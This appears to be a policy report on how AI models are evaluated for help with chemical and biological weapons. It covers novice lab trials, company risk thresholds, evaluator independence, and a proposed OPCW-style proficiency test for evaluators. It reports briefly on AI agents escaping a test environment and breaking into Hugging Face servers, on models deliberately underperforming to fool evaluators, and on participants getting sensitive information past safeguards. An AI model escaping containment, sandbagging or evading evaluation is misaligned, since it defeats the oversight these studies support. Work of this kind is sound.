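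Ratios can mislead even in a well-run trial. If a model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 people to 5 in 1,000, the uplift is fivefold, but only four more people succeed. A rise from 200 in 1,000 to 600 in 1,000 is only threefold, but 400 more people succeed. Readers therefore need the success rates with and without the model to interpret the ratio.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of hands-on work. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

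The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had training in safety and in using models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. Their five tasks simulated the work of producing a dangerous virus, using a harmless one instead. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

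Four of the 77 people with models completed all three of the project's core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was inconclusive because so few people completed the tasks. The researchers chose its size assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results can rule out a very large effect on these tasks in 2025, but they are not good evidence that models don't help.

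The partial results mostly favoured the models. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

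Participants' opinions were not a reliable measure of whether the models helped. Over the eight weeks, participants with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show careful handling.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. A model might help with those parts more or less than it helped with the tasks in the trial.

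### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues got a far more alarming result from novices who worked only on computers. Ten people without a science background answered written biology questions over two months, and 47 with a science background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With models, they also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

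Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The models often did better alone than participants did with their help, so participants were not getting everything the models were capable of. But the sample was small, and the evidence for the written questions comes from just ten people.

The AI Security Institute's findings fall between these two studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a grader's opinion of a document. Its internal studies also found that novices with access to models could succeed at difficult laboratory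 tasks. This is consistent with the trial in Massachusetts, where some novices succeeded with models and some without. It is still unclear how many more novices succeed because of the model.

The kind of work explains the gap between the two 2026 papers better than the age of the models does, because Hong's participants and Zhang's had mostly the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang's participants were finished once they found the right answer, while Hong's still had to keep cells alive and handle small volumes accurately in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues also found that models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice who can't recognise such a mistake may lose days to it.

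The age of the models matters more when someone applies either result to the present. Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Current models make fewer mistakes and can work as agents for much longer, so a repeat with these models might well find more uplift.

Newer models still have some of the faults that held back novices in 2025. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1's advice contained errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Until somebody challenged it, the model also reassured users that practical obstacles wouldn't be a problem.

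### Thresholds in the newest system cards

A capability threshold is meant to turn such evidence into a decision. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

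Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether its recent models reach CB-1 but treats them as if they do. It protects them with filters that check requests in real time, limits on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

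In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor judgement. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with plant specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. The model had apparently closed most of the gap between a specialist and a general biologist.

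Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the job would have been impossible without the model. But the exercise had no comparison team working without it, and Hong's trial gives good reason to distrust people's guesses about what a model adds.

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the results. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to save skilled people a lot of time without yet producing plans that graders expect to work.

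In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's main threshold, High, if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the product as High without definitive evidence that the model could do this. A year later, OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In September, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical, the level above High, but that rating was for cybersecurity.

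In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it starts by looking for scenarios in which the model's help could let an attacker do additional harm on a severe scale. It draws on published research, past cases, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. It calls its estimates "highly uncertain" because there have been few attacks to learn from. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment before a model becomes dangerous enough to reach a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

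These thresholds measure different things, so two companies could test the same model, agree on everything it can do, and still reach different verdicts. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are mainly about people with little training, while CB-2 is about replacing rare experts. Google's approach also depends on how much damage would follow.

### Very little of this is about chemistry

The companies test for help with chemical weapons less than their labels suggest. Anthropic's five kinds of automated test for Mythos 5.1 were all biological, and so was the planning exercise. The chemical evidence in that part of the card comes from expert probing, including ratings from just three chemistry experts. Two rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0.

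Three people are too few to settle such a large disagreement. They may have tried different projects, or the third may have been less skilled at getting help from a model. Their average score is meaningless unless we know which explanation is right. A larger panel trying the same harmless problems could show whether the model or the expert caused the difference in scores.

In a post on its testing, Anthropic wrote that biological weapons were a major early focus because of their potential consequences. That priority is reasonable, since diseases, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person. But it doesn't justify assuming that the biological results also hold for chemistry.

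Some findings from biology tests may also apply to chemistry. A model that is good at explaining papers and troubleshooting experiments in biology is probably good at both in chemistry. Hands-on skill is less likely to carry over, because keeping cells alive for weeks has little in common with controlling a hazardous reaction. The OPCW's working group on AI also relied on biological evidence for this point.

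No controlled trial of chemical uplift, in a laboratory or on a computer, appears to have been published by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute has tested models on both chemistry and biology, but its headline figures combine the two. OpenAI also gives a single rating for biological and chemical risk, so a reader can't tell whether a model rated High would be dangerous in both fields or only one. The closest thing to a laboratory trial is the case of one undergraduate with an automated reactor, which Jason Hein described to the OPCW's working group.

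### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

Each company decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. None of the thresholds is a test score, so the decision depends on how staff weigh a lot of evidence. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would catch a dangerous jump in ability in advance.

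The thresholds themselves change. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, two months after the difficult decision on Mythos 5, includes an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Each change makes it harder for outsiders to compare one verdict with the next, though a company can have good reasons to improve a definition.

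Once Anthropic has put safeguards in place for a threshold, it may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This makes sense for the company, because the answer would no longer change what it does, but outsiders would lose information they could have used to track how fast the danger was growing.

An independent group can test the public version of a model without asking anyone, but the safeguards will heavily affect its results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. An independent group therefore needs the company's cooperation to find out how much the underlying model could help an attacker.

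Outside groups contribute to Anthropic's tests. For Mythos 5.1, SecureBio and two consulting firms helped develop the long virology tasks, and Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs. But Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself and made the final decision. The card's chemical and biological section includes no outside judgment on whether the model crossed either threshold.

The AI Security Institute is more independent because it belongs to the British government, and it has tested over 30 advanced models. But in December 2025 it acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its public report shows combined trends, so readers can use it to follow the field but not to see how a particular model did.

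Even academic-style research isn't fully separate from the companies. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, funded Hong's trial. Each had a seat on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication, but neither had authority over the trial's design. The researchers also registered their plans in advance, which limited anyone's ability to change the research question after seeing the results.

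If a company chooses to show outsiders confidential evidence, they can still publish an unwelcome opinion. In a case that wasn't about weapons, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. That part argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research. Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished material, and in the original version of its review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

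Such access also depends on the company's employees. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

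Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

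OpenAI gave no details of what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether it was right to fire them. A company needs to protect some secrets, particularly about weapons or weaknesses in its security. But whoever was right, the dispute could make employees more cautious with evaluators, since staff who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. That would matter because evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations, including which test went badly or which document to ask for.

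### Weaknesses a standing review might address

**Tests can stop being useful.** Anthropic plans to retire its test on the screening of DNA orders because it doubts that a design that scores well would work in a laboratory. Mythos 5.1 also scored above Anthropic's notable level on both long virology tasks, so those tasks can no longer give early warning that models are nearing that level. Each company decides when to replace its own tests, and no outside body is responsible for keeping some tests unchanged so that people can compare models over several years.

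**Good trials are slow.** Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, the models used in a laboratory trial will nearly always have been replaced by the time the results come out. Evaluators need a way to combine an old trial with new quick tests to estimate what the same trial would find today, and nobody has shown that they can do this reliably.

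**Companies report results on different scales.** A score of 2 on Anthropic's uplift scale has no equivalent in OpenAI's High rating or Google's estimates of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives an overview of emerging industry practices but doesn't commit any company to a particular test. Without a common baseline, such as one set of harmless tasks and one comparison group, a government can't tell which company's model gives the most help.

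**Companies rarely say in advance what would change their minds.** Anthropic publishes the scores it considers notable on its automated tests, but it calls those tests necessary but not sufficient, and its final judgement also depends on expert opinion. It has not published what result from an expert exercise would lead it to declare the CB-2 threshold crossed. A review could press each company to name such a result before testing its next model.

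**The most important evidence is the hardest to check.** Detailed results about weapons can help an attacker, so companies and governments have good reason to withhold them. Members of a standing review could see these results only if they could keep secrets and the companies trusted them. After October, the review would also need clear rules on what a company's staff may tell its members.

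## Which of the Board's practices would improve AI evaluations?

Proficiency tests would probably improve AI evaluations the most, because nobody routinely checks whether AI evaluators get the right answer. These tests come from the OPCW's network of laboratories, while the other five practices considered here come from the Board or the treaty it serves. Most of those five need changes before AI evaluators copy them, because under the OPCW's own versions some advice has drifted and some conclusions have been hard to check.

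### Fixed questions in published terms of reference

The OPCW's working group on AI had to answer the same published questions about every technology. AI companies mostly choose their own questions and rarely say in advance which result would change their minds, so a company can give the most space to the tests that came out well.

A shared set of questions for anyone testing a model for help with weapons could be short:

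- What can people at each level of skill do with this model that they couldn't do with the internet alone?
- Which obstacles remain, and did anyone test whether the model helps with them?
- What is the evidence for chemistry, separately from biology?
- Which result, named before testing began, would have changed the verdict?

Fixed questions don't guarantee good answers, as the working group's thin treatment of AI's limits showed. Developers could also prepare for questions they know are coming, but the test tasks can stay private even if the questions are published. Publishing the questions makes thin answers easy to spot. If companies had to answer the third question, several would have to write "not tested" or "three experts, who disagreed", and governments would learn something from that.

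A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. But each developer still writes its own framework, so the questions differ from one company to the next.

### A written response to each recommendation

The OPCW's Director-General responds to the Board in writing and fairly quickly. CBW Events lists the Board's report for the 2018 Review Conference under 30 April and the response under 1 June, which left governments more than five months to read both before the conference. Outside reviewers of AI models have no assurance of such a response, since a company may take their advice, argue with it or say nothing.

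In an AI version of this practice, a company would publish a reply to each recommendation, saying whether it accepts the advice and why, who will carry it out, and by when. The OPCW asks for less than this, and Arias sometimes welcomed the Board's proposals without committing to anything. A company whose lawyers review its replies might be even vaguer.

The OPCW's rules for laboratories are a better model. A laboratory that makes any error in a proficiency test must send a detailed report on the cause and the remedy, or the OPCW bars it from the next test (OPCW, 2026). An AI reviewer could likewise decline to assess a company's next model until the company had answered the last set of recommendations, and say so publicly. The company could still ignore the advice, but its customers and governments would know.

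### Short expert groups under a standing board

Some problems in AI testing are too big to resolve within one company's release schedule and too narrow for a general committee. A standing board could assign them to temporary groups. One group of a dozen chemists and evaluators could spend four months finding out why experts disagreed so widely about one Anthropic model's help with chemistry. Another could work out how to use quick tests to update an old laboratory trial. The board would publish both reports unaltered, as the OPCW does, and keep any comments of its own separate. It would also keep a record of each group's findings and decide when to reopen a subject.

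The Board's process may be too slow for AI evaluations. The OPCW's group on AI reported 22 months after the Board first asked for it, and new models come out every few months. However, ten of those 22 months fell before the group's year began or after it ended, so an organisation with money already set aside could be much quicker. The choice of subject also matters, because a verdict on one model is soon out of date, while a better way of comparing experts' ratings would still be useful several models later.

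The Board's closest counterpart in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. The updates show that a large group of scientists can publish more than once a year, but these scientists summarise published research and don't design tests or see confidential results.

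### An open-ended rule with lists that can change

The treaty's schedules support a much broader ban. AI developers already have part of this arrangement, because their thresholds refer to serious help with weapons in general while their tests cover particular tasks. They don't have a shared list of tests or anyone to keep one current.

The list could name the kinds of work that every evaluator should examine, such as planning, troubleshooting and finding materials, while the detailed tasks stay private. A review every few months could drop tests that models now pass easily and add new ones, while keeping a few unchanged for comparison. If an evaluator found a danger that no test covered, the open-ended rule would require the developer to investigate it.

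This part of the treaty is also the hardest to transfer, because the general purpose criterion depends on intent. A government that fills a shell with chlorine has shown its purpose, but a model gives the same explanation to a toxicologist and a poisoner, so its answer doesn't reveal what the user intends. The AI rule would therefore have to depend on uplift, which is harder to establish than the contents of a shell. The rule should lead to an investigation first, and to restrictions only if the investigation finds a real problem, because otherwise any critic could hold up a release with an alarming chatbot answer.

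Evaluators should also not copy the treaty's process for updating its lists, which leaves every proposal to governments. Technical staff or an expert board should be able to change a list of AI tests without a vote by governments or companies.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar structure. Companies that sign it must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons, and must also look for others. But the code leaves the choice of tests largely to each company.

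### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

Designated laboratories analyse the samples that OPCW inspectors can't analyse on site. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), who runs Turkey's designated laboratory, describes the process in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*. Inspectors usually send a sample to the OPCW's technology centre in the Netherlands, which gives it a new code and sends it to two laboratories in different places. If the two agree, a government that dislikes the result will find it harder to blame it on one laboratory's mistake.

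The OPCW has run official proficiency tests since 1996, now usually two a year. For each test, one experienced laboratory prepares the samples and another helps evaluate the results. In the 58th, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results.

The preparing laboratory adds several chemicals relevant to the Convention to a material such as soil or an organic liquid, at a few parts per million. It often also adds diesel fuel or another interfering substance, which makes the chemicals extremely difficult to identify, according to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*. Each participant receives two sets of three samples. Each set has a sample containing the test chemicals, a blank of similar material with nothing added, and a control containing its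 own chemicals.

Participants then have 15 days to report what they found. Under OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), they must identify each chemical by at least two different techniques and hand over all the supporting data. They gain a point for each chemical they identify and lose one for each they miss. A laboratory that finds six out of seven therefore scores five, two points below the maximum. The OPCW (1997) turns the scores into grades:

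| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identifies every added chemical |
| B | Misses one |
| C | Misses more than one, but identifies more than it misses |
| D | Misses more than it identifies |
| F | Reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, or fails to report on time |

The rules treat a false identification much more severely than a miss. A laboratory that makes even one fails the whole test, probably because in a real case it could lead to a false accusation against a government. Laboratories still make this mistake. In the 51st test, in 2022, participants reported seven chemicals that weren't there (OPCW, 2022).

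A correct answer without enough evidence counts as a miss. In the 58th test, a Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because its data were not good enough for any of them. This rule discourages guessing and prepares laboratories for real investigations, in which a government under suspicion will search the data for faults.

Participants see their provisional results and have two weeks to comment before the OPCW publishes the grades. The 25 regular participants in the 58th test received 12 As, eight Bs, three Cs and two Ds. The laboratories that got As included two each from Russia and China and one each from Iran, Britain and the United States. Governments that agree on very little accept the same test, though they still argue about who carried out an attack.

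Results from the 56th test, a year earlier, were worse. The OPCW (2025) gave 24 regular participants seven As, five Bs, six Cs, five Ds and one failure for a late report. The 16 laboratories that reported on time but scored below an A all missed the same chemical, including designated laboratories with good records, such as those in Germany and Spain. So many laboratories missing the same chemical suggests a weakness in shared methods or reference data, which a laboratory checking only its own work probably would not have noticed.

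The early tests also found weaknesses. In the sixth, held in 1999, none of the 20 laboratories that the OPCW could score identified and properly documented every added chemical (OPCW, 2000).

### Gaining and losing designated status

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. It needs an accredited quality system and must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) also requires three As, or two As and a B, in the laboratory's three most recent tests. Bekiroğlu Ataş points out that this means missing no more than one chemical across all three.

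A laboratory has to maintain this standard and normally take a test at least once a year. If its grades fall, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. A suspended laboratory can recover by meeting the standard again. For instance, Japan's laboratory got C, C and B in its last three tests, so it would need an A in each of its next two.

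Earlier editions of the status note, from the OPCW (2000), OPCW (2007) and OPCW (2024), show how many laboratories were under suspension at different times:

| Date | Designated laboratories | Of these, suspended |
|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 13 | 3 |
| March 2007 | 18 | 7 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 1 |
| March 2026 | 29 | 4 |

These are snapshots, so they don't show how many laboratories have ever lost their status, and they don't capture every departure. An Algerian laboratory was on the list in August 2024 and gone by March 2026, and the OPCW gave no reason. Still, the system had suspended more than a third of its laboratories at one point, including one of the two American ones, so it is clearly more than a formality.

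Laboratories that analyse blood, urine and other samples from people fall under a separate scheme with less room for error. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024), a single C or two Bs in a row leads to suspension. In August 2024, one of 18 laboratories was under suspension.

The OPCW also checks laboratories during real investigations by sending control samples, whose contents it knows, along with the real ones. Since 2016, its *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) have allowed a laboratory that analyses these samples well to receive an A in the next test without taking it, provided the analysis involved at least as much work as a test.

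### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

Companies, government institutes and independent groups all publish judgements about dangerous models, but readers have little basis for deciding whose judgement is better. When an evaluator concludes that a model knows little, the conclusion may be correct, or the evaluator's staff may have asked the wrong questions. The OPCW's method could distinguish between these cases.

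In this invented example, a coordinator prepares ten AI models that all know general chemistry. Five of them also know a harmless specialist subject that calls for the same kind of planning and troubleshooting as weapons work. The coordinator has removed that subject from the other five models' training. Four evaluators receive all ten models under code names, without knowing how many of each kind there are. They have 15 days to identify the models with the specialist knowledge and show their evidence.

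| Invented evaluator | Missed dangers, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 5 | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| South | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| East | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| West | 2 | 2 | 6 |

North's judgement deserves the most trust. South never raises a false alarm but misses most of the capable models, perhaps because its staff give up when a model answers badly the first time. A developer who relied on South could release a dangerous model in good faith. East catches every capable model, but only by calling nearly every model dangerous, so its warnings mean little. East and West have the same total but need different remedies, so the grades should count false alarms and missed models separately.

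One round would be enough to be confident only about North. Tossing a coin for each model would get at least six right about 38 per cent of the time and at least seven right about 17 per cent. If South kept up its rate over three rounds and 30 models, the chance of doing as well by tossing a coin would be about 2 per cent. The OPCW looks at three tests in a row, and AI evaluators would have the same reason to do so.

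AI evaluators would have to change the scoring. In the OPCW's test, a laboratory fails for a false alarm but only loses points for a miss. In AI testing a miss is usually worse, because it can lead to the release of a dangerous model to millions of people, while a false alarm delays a product or keeps a useful tool from researchers. But false alarms must still lower the score, or East would get the top grade despite its false alarms.

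Evaluators should also have to support each answer with evidence, as laboratories do. If all four evaluators missed the same model, the coordinator would have found a blind spot in their shared methods.

### Why AI has no equally certain sample

The laboratory that prepares a soil sample knows what is in it before any participant opens the package, because its own chemists added the chemical. They can measure the amount, check that the chemical hasn't broken down and compare the sample with a blank.

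A coordinator who removes a subject from a model's training can't be so sure that the knowledge is gone. The filter may miss some documents, and a capable model may infer what was removed from what it did learn. Whether a model has an ability also depends on who tests it and with what tools. If North got expert answers out of a model that was supposed to lack the knowledge, the coordinator might have to conclude that North was right and the answer key was wrong. The answer key for a chemical sample can also be wrong, but a chemist has independent ways to check it.

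In a 2025 study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject and resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the knowledge. But they could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the conversation. Evaluators could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about such a model's abilities, depending on whether they let it search the web, so the test rules would have to say which tools are allowed.

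Adding knowledge to a model gives a more certain answer key than removing it. A coordinator could invent a harmless procedure, train some of the models on it and ask evaluators to identify which ones. This is closer to adding a chemical to soil, because no model could have learned the procedure elsewhere. But it tests a narrower skill, because evaluators also have to judge how much a model would help a beginner, and an answer key for that would require a long trial with people.

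Training a leading model twice, once with a subject and once without, would also be extremely expensive, and only the developers could do it. Small models are affordable, but an evaluator who does well on them might do badly on a system that can use tools for hours or detect that it is being tested. A passing grade on small models would therefore show only basic competence, and a failing grade would be more informative.

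The OPCW has held off on officially grading uncertain new tests until they are ready. Between 2016 and 2024 it ran seven exercises and one trial test on toxins from living things. It then ran a second trial, which ended in March 2026. In that trial, 21 of the 26 regular participants received an A and none reported a false positive, according to the OPCW (2026), but the results still don't count towards any participant's designation. AI evaluators can't wait ten years, but they too could begin with exercises that don't affect anyone's reputation.

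### How close AI evaluators have come

AI researchers have already tried the main idea on a small scale. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, did not. The exercise therefore tested the teams' access as well as their skill. An AI proficiency test would need to separate the two, for instance by giving every evaluator the same access.

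In December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues reported on a harder exercise at the AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability, and a second team could not reliably tell these from the others. The second team knew that deception was likely, so there is good reason to doubt low scores from evaluators who aren't looking for it. Neither exercise covered weapons, led to a public grade or became a regular test.

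Government institutes have done more joint testing. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members had completed three joint exercises by July 2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on a model from Meta and learned that small differences in method could change the results. The second compared models in ten languages, and the third tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

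These exercises resemble the practice rounds that come before a proficiency test. They can show that two institutes get different results from the same model, but the organisers hadn't included a known right answer, so they couldn't tell which institute was wrong. None of the three exercises covered chemical or biological weapons.

Independent evaluators have started to set standards. In December 2025 several groups, including METR and Transluce, launched the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, such as sufficient access to the model and independence from the company that made it. Like a laboratory's accreditation, meeting AEF-1 is useful evidence that an evaluator can work properly, but it does not show that the evaluator will reach the right conclusion. The OPCW requires evidence of both.

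AI evaluators also have no designation to lose. Laboratories try hard to keep theirs because the OPCW sends real samples only to those in good standing. A poor grade would matter to an AI evaluator only if governments or developers stopped relying on its reports.

### Publishing conclusions and restricting dangerous detail

After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW published a short summary confirming Britain's finding about the chemical involved. It put the chemical's name and structure in a restricted report for member states, so their governments could check the evidence.

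The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories contribute to a particular activity, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, but it publishes every laboratory's test grades and the number of chemicals each one missed. Readers can therefore have some confidence in an unnamed laboratory, because every laboratory eligible for the work has passed the same tests. AI companies could use the same arrangement for experts who don't want their names attached to weapons research.

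AI evaluators who withhold detailed results could still publish how many experts took part, how far their ratings differed and what the comparison group was allowed to use, since none of this helps an attacker. Reviewers with full access could state whether the public summary fairly represents the restricted evidence, and publish any disagreement.

Outsiders would have to take some of this on trust, and secrecy tends to spread to information that doesn't need protecting. The Board's 2023 report left out even its references to published papers. California's law has a useful safeguard against this. Developers may remove details from their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A reviewer can then ask to see the removed details.

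Sometimes publishing even the conclusion of an evaluation is dangerous. Announcing that one company's public model gives unusually good help with chemical weapons would tell attackers which model to use. Security researchers who find a software flaw face the same problem, and they usually give the developer a fixed period to fix it before they publish. An AI reviewer could do the same, with a deadline that the company can't extend on its own.

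## Who could run a standing scientific review of AI and weapons?

No existing body could run this review alone. The OPCW can call on chemists who understand nerve agents, a few government institutes can test AI models before release, and the European Union can make developers answer questions. A good review would have to combine these abilities, or governments would have to create a new body.

The reviewers would need access to models before release, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some would need clearance to handle weapons information, because the most important test results are too dangerous to publish. They should be independent of the companies they review, and of governments that might prefer a particular answer. They would have to work quickly, and someone with the power to act should be required to respond to them. Otherwise their warnings could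 go unanswered, as the Board's advice on factories that use microbes did.

### Panels that write reports

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both bring scientists together to summarise research for governments. Governments commissioned the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. The report covers chemical and biological weapons among many other risks, but no government or company has to respond to it.

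The UN General Assembly created its panel by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General picked 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. They serve as individuals and must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. UN staff support the panel but don't review or approve its findings, which protects them well from political editing.

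The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia and China voted in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has worked fairly fast. It first met on 3 March and released its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Before then, the panel plans to update the preliminary report and write short briefs on new developments.

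A brief on AI and weapons would test the limits of the panel's mandate, which covers only "the non-military domain". That probably includes a terrorist's use of a chatbot but not a government's weapons programme, an awkward line to draw because the same model could help both. The panel also can't prescribe policy, so it could report that models help novices with dangerous chemistry but not tell a company to withhold one. Because it summarises existing research, it can't make up for the lack of published trials on chemical uplift.

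### Bodies that know chemistry or models

The OPCW is the only international candidate with its own experts on chemical weapons, rules for handling confidential information, and a network of laboratories that can check difficult chemistry. In April 2024, before its working group began, it invited ten outside experts for a two-day discussion of what AI could do in chemistry and where it was heading.

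The OPCW has no mandate over AI misuse and no access to unreleased models. It also can't currently pay for all its regular work. Biological weapons other than toxins are outside its field. The Director-General responds to advice from its Scientific Advisory Board but has no authority over AI companies.

The government institutes have the opposite strengths. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, lists the ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release, under agreements with the companies. The network itself has no such access and can't require a developer to do anything.

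The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government, which now coordinates the network, announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the members' work quite well, because they mostly compare methods and don't publish joint verdicts on models.

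By July 2026, about 20 months after the network launched, its members had finished their first guide to good practice. The guide covers how outside evaluators can choose what to measure, get a model to perform at its best, and make results comparable. This advice would also help with chemical tests if someone supplied the expertise in chemistry.

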